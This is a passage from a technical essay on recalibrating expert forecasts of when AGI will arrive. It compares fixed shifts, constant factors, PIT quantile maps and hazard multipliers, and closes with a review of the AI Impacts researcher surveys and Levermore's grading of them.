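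ln T′ = a + b₁ × ln m + b₂ × (ln T − ln m)

In this version, m is the median of the original forecast, b₁ controls how the correction changes from near milestones to distant ones, and b₂ controls the spread of each forecast around its median. When there is only one forecast to correct, b₁ isn't needed separately because choosing the new median already includes its effect, and b₂ is the b in the earlier table.

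b₁ and b₂ can easily lie on opposite sides of 1. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg describes reference class forecasting as moving the best guess towards the average of similar projects while widening the range around it. This brings the medians of different forecasts closer together (b₁ below 1) and makes each forecast less certain (b₂ above 1). Estimating b₂ for AI requires forecasters who gave whole distributions, and enough outcomes to see where in those distributions the arrival dates fell.

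Even for software, people disagree about whether b₂ should depend on how close the finish is. In 1981 the engineer Barry Boehm drew the "cone of uncertainty", a diagram in which early estimates may be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and later ones by much less. A chapter called *The Cone of Uncertainty* points out that Boehm set these ranges subjectively, to cover 80% of cases, and that later writers mistook them for data. According to the chapter, the project records published in Little (2006), *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, contradicted the diagram. A summary of Little's talk, *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty*, puts the sample at more than one hundred projects from a single company.

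### Why projects are an imperfect guide to AI

The software data measure effort, not the dates that milestone forecasts predict. Jones and Nichols stress that their times include only direct work on a task, which seldom fills more than half of a developer's week. A task can take exactly the predicted four hours and still finish three weeks late because the developer was busy with something else.

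Project estimates also affect the people who make them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) attributes part of the problem to strategic misrepresentation, in which planners understate costs and delays to win approval. Jones and Cullum add that a firm bidding for a contract has reason to estimate low, while a developer on an internal task may estimate high to finish early. AI forecasters may have incentives too, but there is no reason to expect those incentives to produce the same factor.

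A project's plan can also move its finish date towards the planned one. Managers who are running late can drop features or add staff, and a team with time to spare may use all of it (Parkinson's law), though Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no strong evidence of Parkinson's law in the Hong Kong budgets. A survey that puts AGI in 2050 gives nobody a deadline, so it doesn't have this effect on the arrival date.

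Unfinished work is another source of distortion. The Hong Kong study covers only completed roads, and Jones and Cullum's snapshot contained 1,848 tasks still in development and 166 that the company had cancelled. The distortion is modest for most projects, since nearly all of them finish eventually. It matters more for AI forecasts, because the censored milestones (those not yet reached) include most of the distant ones.

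The most important difference between construction projects and AI milestones may be what has to happen to complete them. A construction project ends when its last essential activity ends, so a delay in any one can delay the whole project. Vazquez's model treats a project's delay as roughly the largest of its activities' delays. A typical AI milestone needs only one success by any of several competing companies, so the other companies' failures do not delay it. Projects therefore have a tendency to run late that many AI milestones lack. The panel's AGI question has features of both. Any company's system can meet it, but that system has to beat professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in one occupation can delay the date.

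## Mapping forecast quantiles to observed frequencies

A fixed shift is suited to forecasts that are all wrong by the same number of years, and a constant factor to forecasts that are all wrong by the same proportion. Another correction keeps the dates and changes their probabilities. If half of past milestones arrived by the dates a panel had given a 25% chance, the panel's next "25% by 2039" becomes "50% by 2039".

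Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, argued that statisticians should judge a series of forecasts only by comparing each forecast with its outcome, however the forecaster arrived at it. The PIT value makes that comparison possible across milestones with very different dates. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, turned it into a correction for machine-learning models, and their procedure works the same way for a panel:

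1. For each past milestone with a known arrival date y, compute the PIT value u = F(y), using the forecast for that milestone.
2. For each probability p, let G(p) be the share of PIT values that are at or below p.
3. In the new forecast, replace F(t) with F′(t) = G(F(t)).

If the past forecasts were correct on average, G(p) is close to p and the correction hardly changes the new forecast. In an example from Kuleshov and colleagues, only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the forecasts' 95% quantiles, so the correction relabels the 95% quantile as the 80% quantile.

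Now suppose a panel has forecast 20 milestones, all of which have since arrived. Ten arrived by their 25% dates, four more by their medians, three more by their 75% dates, and three later still. Applied to the AGI forecast, this record gives:

| Date | Panel's probability | Past milestones that arrived by this quantile | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 14 of 20 | 70% |
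| 2065 | 75% | 17 of 20 | 85% |

The panel's old lower quartile becomes the new median, 13 years away. The new lower quartile is less certain, because the record shows only that ten milestones arrived before their 25% dates, not how long before. If G rises in a straight line between 0 and 25%, the new lower quartile is the panel's old 12.5% date, about 7.6 years away. The same method gives a new upper quartile of about 28 years.

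The past forecasts should be of the same kind as the one being corrected. The AGI forecast combines many experts' answers, so the PIT values should come from the panel's combined forecasts, not from those of individual members. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove that averaging forecasters' probabilities can make a forecast too wide even if each forecaster is well calibrated. A correction estimated from individual forecasts would not account for this extra width.

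Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, used 27 sets of influenza forecasts covering nine seasons to test whether to combine forecasts before or after correcting them. Combining first scored better. Correction improved the average score for every target they tried. It helped almost every forecaster on forecasts one to four weeks ahead, but only about three-quarters of them on the "seasonal" targets. Two of the three seasonal targets, the weeks in which the flu season starts and peaks, are dates, so they are the closest match to AI milestones.

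### Mapping dates instead of probabilities

In climate science, "quantile mapping" usually means something else. Cannon, Sobie and Murdock (2015), in *Bias correction of GCM precipitation by quantile mapping*, describe how researchers use it to correct the rainfall that climate models simulate. They find where a simulated value ranks among the model's past values, then replace it with the observed value of the same rank:

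corrected value = F_observed⁻¹(F_model(value))

Suppose 10 mm is the 90% quantile of a model's past daily rainfall, and 14 mm is the 90% quantile of measured rainfall. Quantile mapping then changes a future simulated day's rainfall from 10 mm to 14 mm and keeps the probability at 90%. PIT recalibration instead keeps the arrival date and changes its probability.

The climate method could also correct AI forecasts. If a panel's past medians were 2, 4 and 8 years, and the milestones took 1, 3 and 5 years, a new median of 4 years would become 3. But the method compares two sorted lists and ignores which forecast belonged to which milestone. If a forecaster expected one milestone in 5 years and another in 20, and they arrived after 20 and 5 years respectively, the method would make no correction, even though the PIT values would show both errors.

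The climate method also provides no correction for values outside the range of past data, such as a 24-year forecast when the longest past forecast was for 8 years. Cannon and colleagues mention two remedies, extrapolating with a fitted curve or applying a constant correction. The second again requires choosing between a fixed shift and a constant factor. Subtracting three years, the error on the longest past forecast, would turn 24 years into 21, while multiplying by 5/8 would turn it into 15.

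Extrapolation can greatly exaggerate projected changes. Cannon and colleagues studied projected changes in the heaviest daily rainfall expected once in 20 years in Canada. Standard quantile mapping produced increases of more than 500% in some places by the 2080s, although the uncorrected models never projected more than 120%. Methods designed to preserve the models' proportional changes produced maximum increases of about 140% to 240%.

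PIT recalibration doesn't require extrapolation in years, because two-year and 24-year forecasts both have a 25% quantile. It does assume that forecasters misjudge a 25% chance in the same way at both horizons. That assumption may be wrong, and it can't be tested with short-range forecasts alone.

### Two simple forms of G

With few outcomes, describing G by a formula with one unknown number is safer than estimating each point on it separately. The fitted curve gives a 32% chance of AGI within 16 years, so moving the median to 16 years requires G(0.32) = 0.5, which many formulas can satisfy.

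One option is a shift on the normal scale:

F′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(F) + 0.46)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability of 25% to −0.67. Adding 0.46 gives −0.21, which Φ converts back to a probability of 42%. The corrected quartiles are about 7.7, 16 and 28 years, so the upper quartile is 3.7 times the lower, up from 3 times before the correction.

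Another option works on the probability that the milestone has not yet arrived:

1 − F′ = (1 − F)^k

This multiplies the hazard by k at every moment. With k at 1.79, the chance of AGI in the first year rises from 0.7% to 1.3%. If ten years pass without AGI, the chance in the eleventh year rises from 2.9% to 5%. If k is a whole number, the formula gives the distribution of the date of the first success among k independent attempts, each with the original curve. If two companies make independent attempts, each with that curve, (1 − F)² is the probability that neither has succeeded yet.

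| Date | Panel's probability | Normal scale, +0.46 | Hazard × 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 42% | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% | 68% | 71% |
| 2065 | 75% | 87% | 92% |

Gneiting and Ranjan study a more flexible formula in which G is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with two shape parameters, α and β. The hazard form is the special case where α is 1 and β is k. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses the beta formula to combine two forecasts of when an event will happen.

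Either form moves a confident forecast less than an uncertain one. Suppose another panel also had a median of 24 years, with quartiles of 22 and 26. Its 32% date would be about 22.6 years away, so the correction would bring its median forward by less than a year and a half. A constant factor of 2/3 would bring it forward by eight years. PIT recalibration therefore suits forecasters whose errors grow with their stated uncertainty, but works poorly when their very confident forecasts are just as late as the rest.

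### When multiplying the hazard speeds up time

For a Weibull curve, multiplying the hazard is the same as multiplying the remaining time by a constant factor. With the panel's curve,

(1 − F(t))^k = exp(−k × (t/31)^1.43) = exp(−(k^(1/1.43) × t/31)^1.43)

The last expression is 1 − F(k^(1/1.43) × t), which is the original curve with time running k^(1/1.43) times as fast. A speed of 1.5 requires k to be 1.5^1.43, or about 1.79. The corrected quartiles are then 8.7, 16 and 26 years, the same as with the constant factor of 2/3.

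The panel's corrected curve has two possible explanations. AI progress might be 1.5 times as fast as the panel expected, or the chance of success at each moment might be 1.79 times as high, perhaps because more companies are trying. Both explanations give the same corrected dates, so we couldn't distinguish them using arrival dates from forecasts with this same curve, however many we collected.

Multiplying the hazard and multiplying the arrival times by a constant factor give the same result only because the curve is Weibull. For the lognormal curve through the same outer quartiles, a hazard multiplier of about 1.87 and a constant factor of 2/3 both move the median from 22.5 years to 15. But the hazard multiplier gives outer quartiles of 9.4 and 23.6 years, while the constant factor gives 8.7 and 26.

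When the remaining time is lognormal, the normal-scale shift is the correction that multiplies it by a constant factor. The logarithm of the remaining time follows a bell curve, so a fixed shift on the normal scale moves every date by the same distance in log time. A shift of about 0.5 gives the factor of 2/3.

The normal scale can also be used to estimate how the spread should change. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each PIT value converts it to the normal scale. If the past forecasts were correct, the converted values should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative mean shows that milestones arrived earlier than forecast. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the forecasts were too narrow and should be 1.5 times as wide on this scale. For lognormal forecasts, this standard deviation is the b₂ of the log-time rule, which could not be estimated from project records.

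### What G cannot correct

Rumack and colleagues also write the correction in terms of the probability density f, which is the slope of F:

f′(t) = g(F(t)) × f(t)

where g is the slope of G. If the original density is zero at some date, the corrected density is zero too. A forecaster who rules out AGI before 2030 will still rule it out after the correction, however often past milestones have arrived on dates the same forecaster considered impossible. Those arrivals all have PIT values of 0, so they show that such surprises happen but not when to expect the next one. Putting them into G would only create a lump of probability on the day of the forecast, like the one that the fixed shift produced. Similarly, no G estimated for the panel's conditional dates can show whether its 80% chance of AGI before 2100 is too low.

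A single G also hides differences between milestones. If a panel's forecasts are consistently too late for mathematics and too early for robotics, its PIT values will cluster at both ends, and G will widen every forecast. Moving the mathematics forecasts earlier and the robotics forecasts later would be better, but that requires a separate G for each field, estimated from fewer outcomes.

Errors can also change over time. Rumack and colleagues found that some influenza forecasters expected too little change from week to week, so their PIT values were too high while cases were rising and too low while cases were falling. They corrected each forecast using forecasts from the same part of other seasons. AI progress doesn't repeat in seasons, so this method can't be used for AI milestone forecasts.

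Repeating forecasts until the outcome is nearly certain causes another problem. By the end of a flu season, most forecasters are almost sure when it peaked, and their PIT values cluster near 0.5 because nearly all the probability is in one week. Rumack and colleagues warn that using those values to correct earlier forecasts makes those forecasts too confident. A panel that keeps forecasting the year of an AI milestone until the milestone is reached could have the same problem.

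### Milestones that have not arrived

Leaving out censored milestones biases G towards early arrival. In the earlier example, a hundred milestones follow the panel's curve and 18 of them arrive within ten years. Someone who estimated G from only those 18 would conclude that every milestone arrives by its 18% date.

Keeping all hundred in the denominator avoids this, but then the shares add up to only 18%. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes the same shortfall in a common calibration test for medical forecasts. The fix it describes uses information from the censored cases to raise the shares to a total of 100%.

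Another repair gives more weight to arrivals that were less likely to be seen. If only a fifth of a panel's forecasts are at least eight years old, an arrival after eight years counts five times, because it stands in for similar arrivals still to come among the newer forecasts. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025) uses such weights and shows that they work in large samples if the model of the censoring is right. For AI forecasts, the censoring is easy to model because each forecast's age is known. But the weights would bias the correction if older forecasts had different errors from newer ones, which is plausible given how much AI has changed.

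Recent methods for medical data differ in whether they correct times or probabilities. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) moves the times at which a patient's forecast reaches fixed percentiles. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) uses the survival probability the forecast gave at the observed time, which is one minus the PIT value. It is meant to fix problems earlier methods had when many cases were censored or most patients were still alive at the end of the study. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) compares a newer method with both by measuring the area between the distribution of PIT values, weighted for censoring, and the straight line a correct forecaster would produce.

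None of this can recover the part of G that nobody has observed. In the example, no milestone has been followed beyond its 18% date, so estimating G above 0.18 requires an assumption about G's shape.

The hazard form makes that assumption, and k is easy to estimate even with censoring. For each milestone, take the date it arrived, or today's date if it hasn't arrived, and compute −ln(1 − F) at that date. This is the total hazard the forecast had assigned so far, and in effect the number of arrivals it predicted. Then

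k = number of arrivals / sum of −ln(1 − F) over all milestones

In the example, the 18 arrivals contribute about 1.7 to the sum and the 82 censored milestones contribute about 16.3. That gives k = 18/18 = 1, which correctly leaves the forecasts unchanged. Without the censored milestones, k would be about 10, and the "corrected" median for AGI would fall from 24 years to less than five.

### How many outcomes the map needs

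The ends of G depend on the fewest observations. If PIT values are evenly distributed, the lowest of ten will average about 0.09. Using the raw shares as G would then give no chance of arrival before the forecast's 9% date, and so no chance of AGI in the next six years. Rumack and colleagues smooth the raw shares to avoid such steps, but the smoothed values are still guesses where observations are missing.

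A binomial calculation shows how large the uncertainty is. Suppose milestones really do arrive by their 10% dates 10% of the time. The share observed among n independent milestones then has a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

which is 9.5 percentage points for ten milestones and 5.5 points for thirty. The distribution is lopsided at such small numbers, so exact binomial intervals are more informative:

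| Independent outcomes | Chance that none arrives by its 10% date | Arrivals that give an estimate of 10% | 95% interval for the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 30 | 4% | 3 | 2% to 27% |

The panel's 10% date for AGI falls in late 2032. If three of thirty milestones arrived by the panel's 10% dates, the true frequency could still plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 27%. A margin of three percentage points either way would require nearly 400 outcomes.

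Larger departures are easier to detect. If the forecasts in the first example had been correct, there would have been only a 1.4% chance of ten or more of the twenty milestones arriving by their 25% dates. *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence* (2026) plots the distribution of PIT values with confidence bands around the straight line, a sensible check before correcting anything. But when there are few outcomes, a curve inside the bands is weak evidence that the forecasts are right. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of models that predict cancer survival, suggests that its calibration test was near the limit of its power with about 30 deaths in each test group.

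Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which lets G take any shape that never falls. This works with enough data. On eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples, it reduced a neural network's calibration error every time and a simpler linear model's six times. For small samples, Rumack and colleagues prefer a beta curve, although its slope at either end is usually zero or infinite, which can badly distort the probability of very early or very late arrival. Their final method is a weighted average of a smoothed version of the raw shares, a beta curve and the uncorrected forecast. The weights are chosen to maximise the score on past forecasts, and including the uncorrected forecast limits overfitting.

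The gain from a correct G is also modest. Rumack and colleagues prove that the expected improvement in the log score, which is the logarithm of the density a forecast gave to the actual outcome, depends only on how unevenly the PIT values are distributed. For the corrections that bring the panel's median to 16 years, the improvement is about 0.11 on the normal scale and 0.14 with the hazard multiplier. By a standard approximation, each number estimated from n outcomes lowers the expected score by about 1/(2n). With thirty outcomes, estimating k alone lowers it by about 0.02. Estimating G separately in ten equal bands requires nine numbers and lowers it by about 0.15, which cancels the gain.

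Even one number, k, is hard to estimate precisely with so few outcomes. Its approximate 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96/√m) to the estimate multiplied by the same factor, where m is the number of arrivals. If ten arrivals gave an estimate of 1.79, the interval would run from 0.96 to 3.3, and the panel's corrected median could be from 10 to 25 years. Thirty arrivals with the same estimate would narrow the median's range to between 12 and 21 years. If the milestones tended to arrive early or late together, both ranges would be wider.

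## How each correction changes the early and late tails

The corrections described so far can all lower the panel's median for AGI from 24 years to 16, as they do in the table, but they give very different chances of arrival in the next four years. Widening the forecast in log time gives a 17% chance of AGI by May 2030, and narrowing it gives 1.3%. The table also shows the chance that AGI arrives after May 2066, more than forty years away. All the figures use the fitted Weibull curve and assume arrival before 2100.

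| Correction | Within 4 years | After more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 23.7% |
| Shift of 19 years, past probability deleted | 14% | 13% |
| Constant factor of 2/3 | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Same median, narrower (b = 0.5) | 1.3% | under 0.1% |
| Same median, wider (b = 1.5) | 17% | 19% |
| Quantile map on the normal scale | 12% | 12% |

The table omits the eight-year shift because its median is 16 years only if dates that have already passed are counted. The shift puts 23% of the probability before May 2030, but 13 of those percentage points fall before the day of the forecast. The table also omits multiplying the hazard by 1.79 because, on a Weibull curve, this gives the same figures as the constant factor.

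### Why the tails differ

Under the log-time rules, the corrected chance of arrival within t years is the panel's original chance of arrival within 24 × (t/16)^(1/b) years. For t = 4, this is 6 years with the constant factor, 1.5 years with b = 0.5 and 9.5 years with b = 1.5. The panel gave AGI very little chance of arriving within 1.5 years, so the narrow version (b = 0.5) gives it very little chance of arriving within 4 years. For t = 40, the corresponding figures are 60, 150 and 44 years. The narrow version leaves almost no chance of arrival after 40 years because hardly any of the fitted curve lies beyond 150 years.

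The 19-year shift produces larger tails at both ends than the constant factor does, because its hazard starts high and then rises slowly. The chance of AGI in the first year is 3.7% under the shift, compared with 1.3% under the constant factor. After forty years without AGI, the hazard is about 6% a year under the shift and about 9% under the constant factor.

The quantile map converts the panel's 5.2% to −1.63 on the normal scale, then adds 0.46 to get −1.16, or 12%. At forty years, the panel's 76.3% chance of arrival becomes 88%, which leaves 12% for later dates. The two tails happen to be equal at the dates chosen.

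### Which orderings depend on the curve

Some of these comparisons hold for any forecast with a median of 24 years. If the near date comes before the new median and the distant date comes after it, increasing b never lowers the probability of either tail. A constant factor below 1 never makes early arrival less likely or late arrival more likely than in the original forecast. The same is true of the normal-scale map with a positive shift and of a hazard multiplier above 1.

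Narrowing has no such guarantee, because it moves the nearest dates later even as it brings the median forward. For arrival within four years, the break-even value of b comes from

24 × (4/16)^(1/b) = 4

which gives b ≈ 0.77. Any stronger narrowing makes AGI by May 2030 less likely than the panel thought, or at best equally likely, whatever the shape of the curve. Someone who believes that the panel is both too slow and too uncertain could therefore end up less worried about the next four years than the panel is. Widening can have the opposite effect on the late tail. With b above about 1.8, arrival after more than forty years becomes more likely than before the correction.

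If the normal-scale map and the hazard multiplier bring the median forward to the same date, the normal-scale map also always gives each tail at least as much probability as the hazard multiplier does. How the constant factor and the 19-year shift compare with these two depends on the curve. The constant factor matches the hazard multiplier on a Weibull curve and the normal-scale map on a lognormal one.

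### Testing the fitted curve

The 5.2% chance of AGI within four years comes from the Weibull formula, not from the panel's answers. A lognormal curve with a median of 24 years and a log spread of 0.815 is a reasonable alternative. (The log spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the remaining time.) Its quartiles are 13.9, 24 and 41.6 years, close to the panel's 13, 24 and 39. The tails are quite different:

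| Correction | Within 4 years, Weibull | Within 4 years, lognormal | After 40 years, Weibull | After 40 years, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 1.4% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| Constant factor of 2/3 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 13% |
| Narrower (b = 0.5) | 1.3% | 0.03% | under 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Wider (b = 1.5) | 17% | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| Normal-scale map | 12% | 4.4% | 12% | 13% |
| Hazard multiplier | 9.1% | 2.6% | 7.6% | 8.3% |

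The choice of curve can affect the probability of AGI within four years more than the correction does. That probability is 5.2% under the uncorrected Weibull and 4.4% under the lognormal, even after the constant factor shortens the lognormal's arrival times by a third. The uncorrected curves differ much less in the probability that AGI takes more than forty years, because forty years is only just above the panel's upper quartile, while four years is far below its lower quartile.

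The 19-year shift has no counterpart on this lognormal curve. The closest shift is about 16.5 years. It brings the rescaled median to about 17 years and gives a 15% probability of arrival within four years and a 22% probability of arrival after forty.

The same quartiles also allow curves more extreme than these two. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, points out that infinitely many curves pass through any given set of quartiles. One of his examples is the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has very heavy tails. Before any correction, a Cauchy distribution fitted in log time with the same quartiles as the lognormal gives a 9.5% chance of AGI within four years. More than half of that falls in the first twelve months, which is hard to believe, but the panel's three dates don't rule it out.

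Asking the panel for its 10% date would help distinguish the curves. That date is late 2030 on the Cauchy curve, late 2032 on the Weibull and late 2034 on the lognormal. But Gosling also warns that a stated 10% might be anything from 7.5% to 12.5%, because people can't report their beliefs exactly. The Weibull's 12.5% date and the lognormal's 7.5% date are both about seven and a half years away, so an answer of late 2033 would fit either of those two curves.

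### Averages and medians in survey forecasts

The choice of curve mattered much less in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski tried Weibull and generalised gamma curves and a different measure of fit. When a gamma curve could not match all three of a respondent's answers, it tended to match two and miss the third. In the worst cases, the miss was always at 10% or 90%.

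His result doesn't mean the AGI tails are reliable. Respondents who answered the fixed-probability questions gave 10% and 90% dates, so their curves were fitted to points outside the quartiles. The combined forecast also averages many people who disagree strongly. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. When respondents are this divided, the early tail comes mostly from those who gave early dates, and the exact shape of each person's curve has little effect.

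How to combine the respondents mattered far more. The published forecasts average everyone's probabilities at each date, while Adamczewski prefers the median probability. In all six cases he plots, the median gave less chance of early arrival and also less chance of very late arrival. The survey's raw answers show the early difference without any fitted curve:

| Question in the 2023 survey | Average answer | Median answer |
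|---|---|---|
| All tasks within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| All tasks within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| All occupations within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| All occupations within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |

Adamczewski's preferred forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The forecast for all tasks in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reaches the same levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Using the median explains only part of this gap, because he also merges the questions about tasks and occupations. The published occupations forecast does not reach 80% until 2843. He reports "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether he takes it over years or probabilities.

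The expert panel's quartiles are also medians of its members' answers. If the panel resembles the researchers Adamczewski studied, averaging the members' probabilities instead would add probability to both the early and late tails of the AGI forecast, even without correcting for past errors.

### The 20% with no agreement before 2100

The panel also put a 20% chance on no majority agreement before 2100 that AGI exists. If a correction applies only to the cases where AGI arrives this century, the chance of arrival within t years is

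0.8 × F′(t)

and the chance of arrival after t years, or of no arrival, is

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − F′(t))

Medical statisticians use the second formula for diseases that some patients survive permanently. In Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, it appears as the mixture cure model, which combines patients who will never have a relapse with others who will have one eventually. The Weibull figures become:

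| Correction | Within 4 years | After 40 years or no arrival | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 39% | 30.6 years |
| Shift of 19 years, rescaled | 11.6% | 31% | 21.7 |
| Constant factor of 2/3 | 7.3% | 26% | 20.4 |
| Narrower (b = 0.5) | 1.0% | 20% | 18.1 |
| Wider (b = 1.5) | 13.5% | 35% | 23.0 |
| Normal-scale map | 9.8% | 30% | 21.3 |

The early tails shrink by a fifth and keep their order. The late tails change much more, because the 20% is larger than most of the differences between the rules. The medians also no longer match, because an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, and the corrections were set to agree only at a conditional chance of 50%.

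The table assumes that every correction leaves the 20% unchanged. But if the 20% includes late arrivals, faster progress could bring some of them into this century, such as an arrival in 2120. A change of pace makes no difference to the cases where AGI never arrives, because multiplying an infinite wait by 2/3 still gives an infinite wait.

The panel's answers fit either interpretation. Without the condition, they give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A lognormal curve with a median of about 30 years and a log spread of 1.0, on which AGI always arrives eventually, gives 20%, 41%, 60% and 81% at those dates. Applying a constant factor of 2/3 to that curve cuts the chance of no AGI before 2100 to 10%. If the panel's remaining 20% meant that AGI never arrives, the same factor would leave that chance at about 20%. Narrowing the lognormal curve with b = 0.5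 would reduce it to about 0.2%.

If the 20% means "never", shifting the whole forecast 19 years earlier and deleting the probability that falls in the past removes only cases in which AGI arrives. Rescaling what remains then raises the chance of "never" from 20% to 29%. The correction is meant to make the forecast more optimistic about the pace of AI, but it would also increase pessimism about whether AGI is possible.

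Quantile maps do the opposite. Applied to the whole forecast at the same strength as before, the normal-scale map lowers the 20% to about 10%, and the hazard multiplier lowers it to about 6%. These maps take only the 80% probability as input and raise it, without distinguishing "later" from "never", so the 20% needs its own correction.

Estimating that correction would require a very long record. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that a patient who has not relapsed by the end of a short study may be cured or may relapse later, and the data look the same in both cases. They describe a test of whether a study is long enough. It divides the share of uncured patients who have yet to relapse by the share of all patients who have not relapsed, and requires the result to be below 5%. If a fifth of a large set of milestones never arrived and the rest followed the panel's Weibull curve, passing this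 test would take about 90 years of records. Cutting the curve off at 2100 would reduce that to about 70 years.

Asking forecasters directly is faster, but their answers need careful interpretation. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey in which 1.2% of respondents ticked "never" for their 10% date, 4.1% for their 50% date and 16.5% for their 90% date. Ticking "never" for the 90% date means that the respondent's probability never reaches 90%, not that machine intelligence will never arrive. The survey's averages exclude these answers, so its median 90% date of 2075 covers only the people who named a year. Counting the "never" answers as infinitely late would move that median to about the 60th percentile of the named years.

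Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked AI researchers separately for the probability that AI systems will never have subjective experience. The median answer was 10% and the average was 29%. Some of the researchers also gave a probability that such systems would exist by 2100, with a median of 70% and an average of 61%. "Never" therefore makes up about a third of the probability not assigned to arrival by 2100 if we use the medians, and about three-quarters if we use the averages. Subjective experience is a very different milestone from AGI, so neither share can be applied to the panel's 20%.

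The panel's 20% also includes cases where AGI exists but most panelists don't agree that it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a similar mix-up in an earlier question. Panelists had forecast what share of the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid", and the report presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. Faster research would not necessarily make disagreement about AGI less likely, because panelists could still dispute whether a system met the definition.

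## The surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

Choosing between these corrections requires forecasts with known outcomes. One of the longest records of AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Grace and her colleagues asked about human-level AI and about 32 narrower tasks, some of which AI systems have since done.

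AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. Each researcher saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random. Half of them gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task would be feasible, and the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. With 352 respondents, each median rests on about 22 answers at most. These are some of the medians:

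| Task | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Chance within ten years (other half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 year | 3 years | 5.5 years | 70% |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 55% |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2 | 7 | 15 | 25% |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 3 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
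| Beat the fastest humans in a 5 km race | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 15 | 35 | 55 | 5% |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 10 | 50 | 90 | 5% |

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. That makes the outcomes harder to grade, because a task that nobody has done may still be feasible.

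### Levermore's test of constant factors

In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, graded the answers given as 10%, 50% and 90% dates. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. Since anything achieved by then must have been feasible up to a year earlier, he compared the outcomes with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones to be met by that point.

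He then computed a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a milestone that AI met and 0 for one it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the milestone is met and 0.81 if it isn't, so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, compared with the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

Levermore also tested the constant factor directly by multiplying or dividing every date by 1.2 and by 1.5 and scoring the results again. Each change made the score worse.

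His scoring used only the probabilities that the survey had asked about. If a task's 10% date was three years away and its 50% date was ten years away, he gave it a 10% chance at 5.5 years, although a smooth curve would give about 24%. This rounding has a large effect because 13 of the 32 tasks had a 10% date of exactly five years, and multiplying by 1.2 moves that date to six years, just past the cut-off. The right-hand column below is based on straight lines between each task's dates, which avoids the jumps. The lines start from zero on the day of the survey and stay at 90% after the last date.

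| Change to every forecast | Levermore's Brier score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.231 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.218 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.216 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.246 |

Levermore's summary gives 0.26 for the first row, while his main text gives 0.27. Recalculating from his table of milestones gives 0.27, but only if every chance before the 10% date counts as zero. His footnote describes rounding those chances up to 10%, which would give 0.24. The same recalculation matches his figures of 0.21 and 0.25, but for the two shorter versions it gives 0.23 and 0.25, where he reports 0.24 and 0.29.

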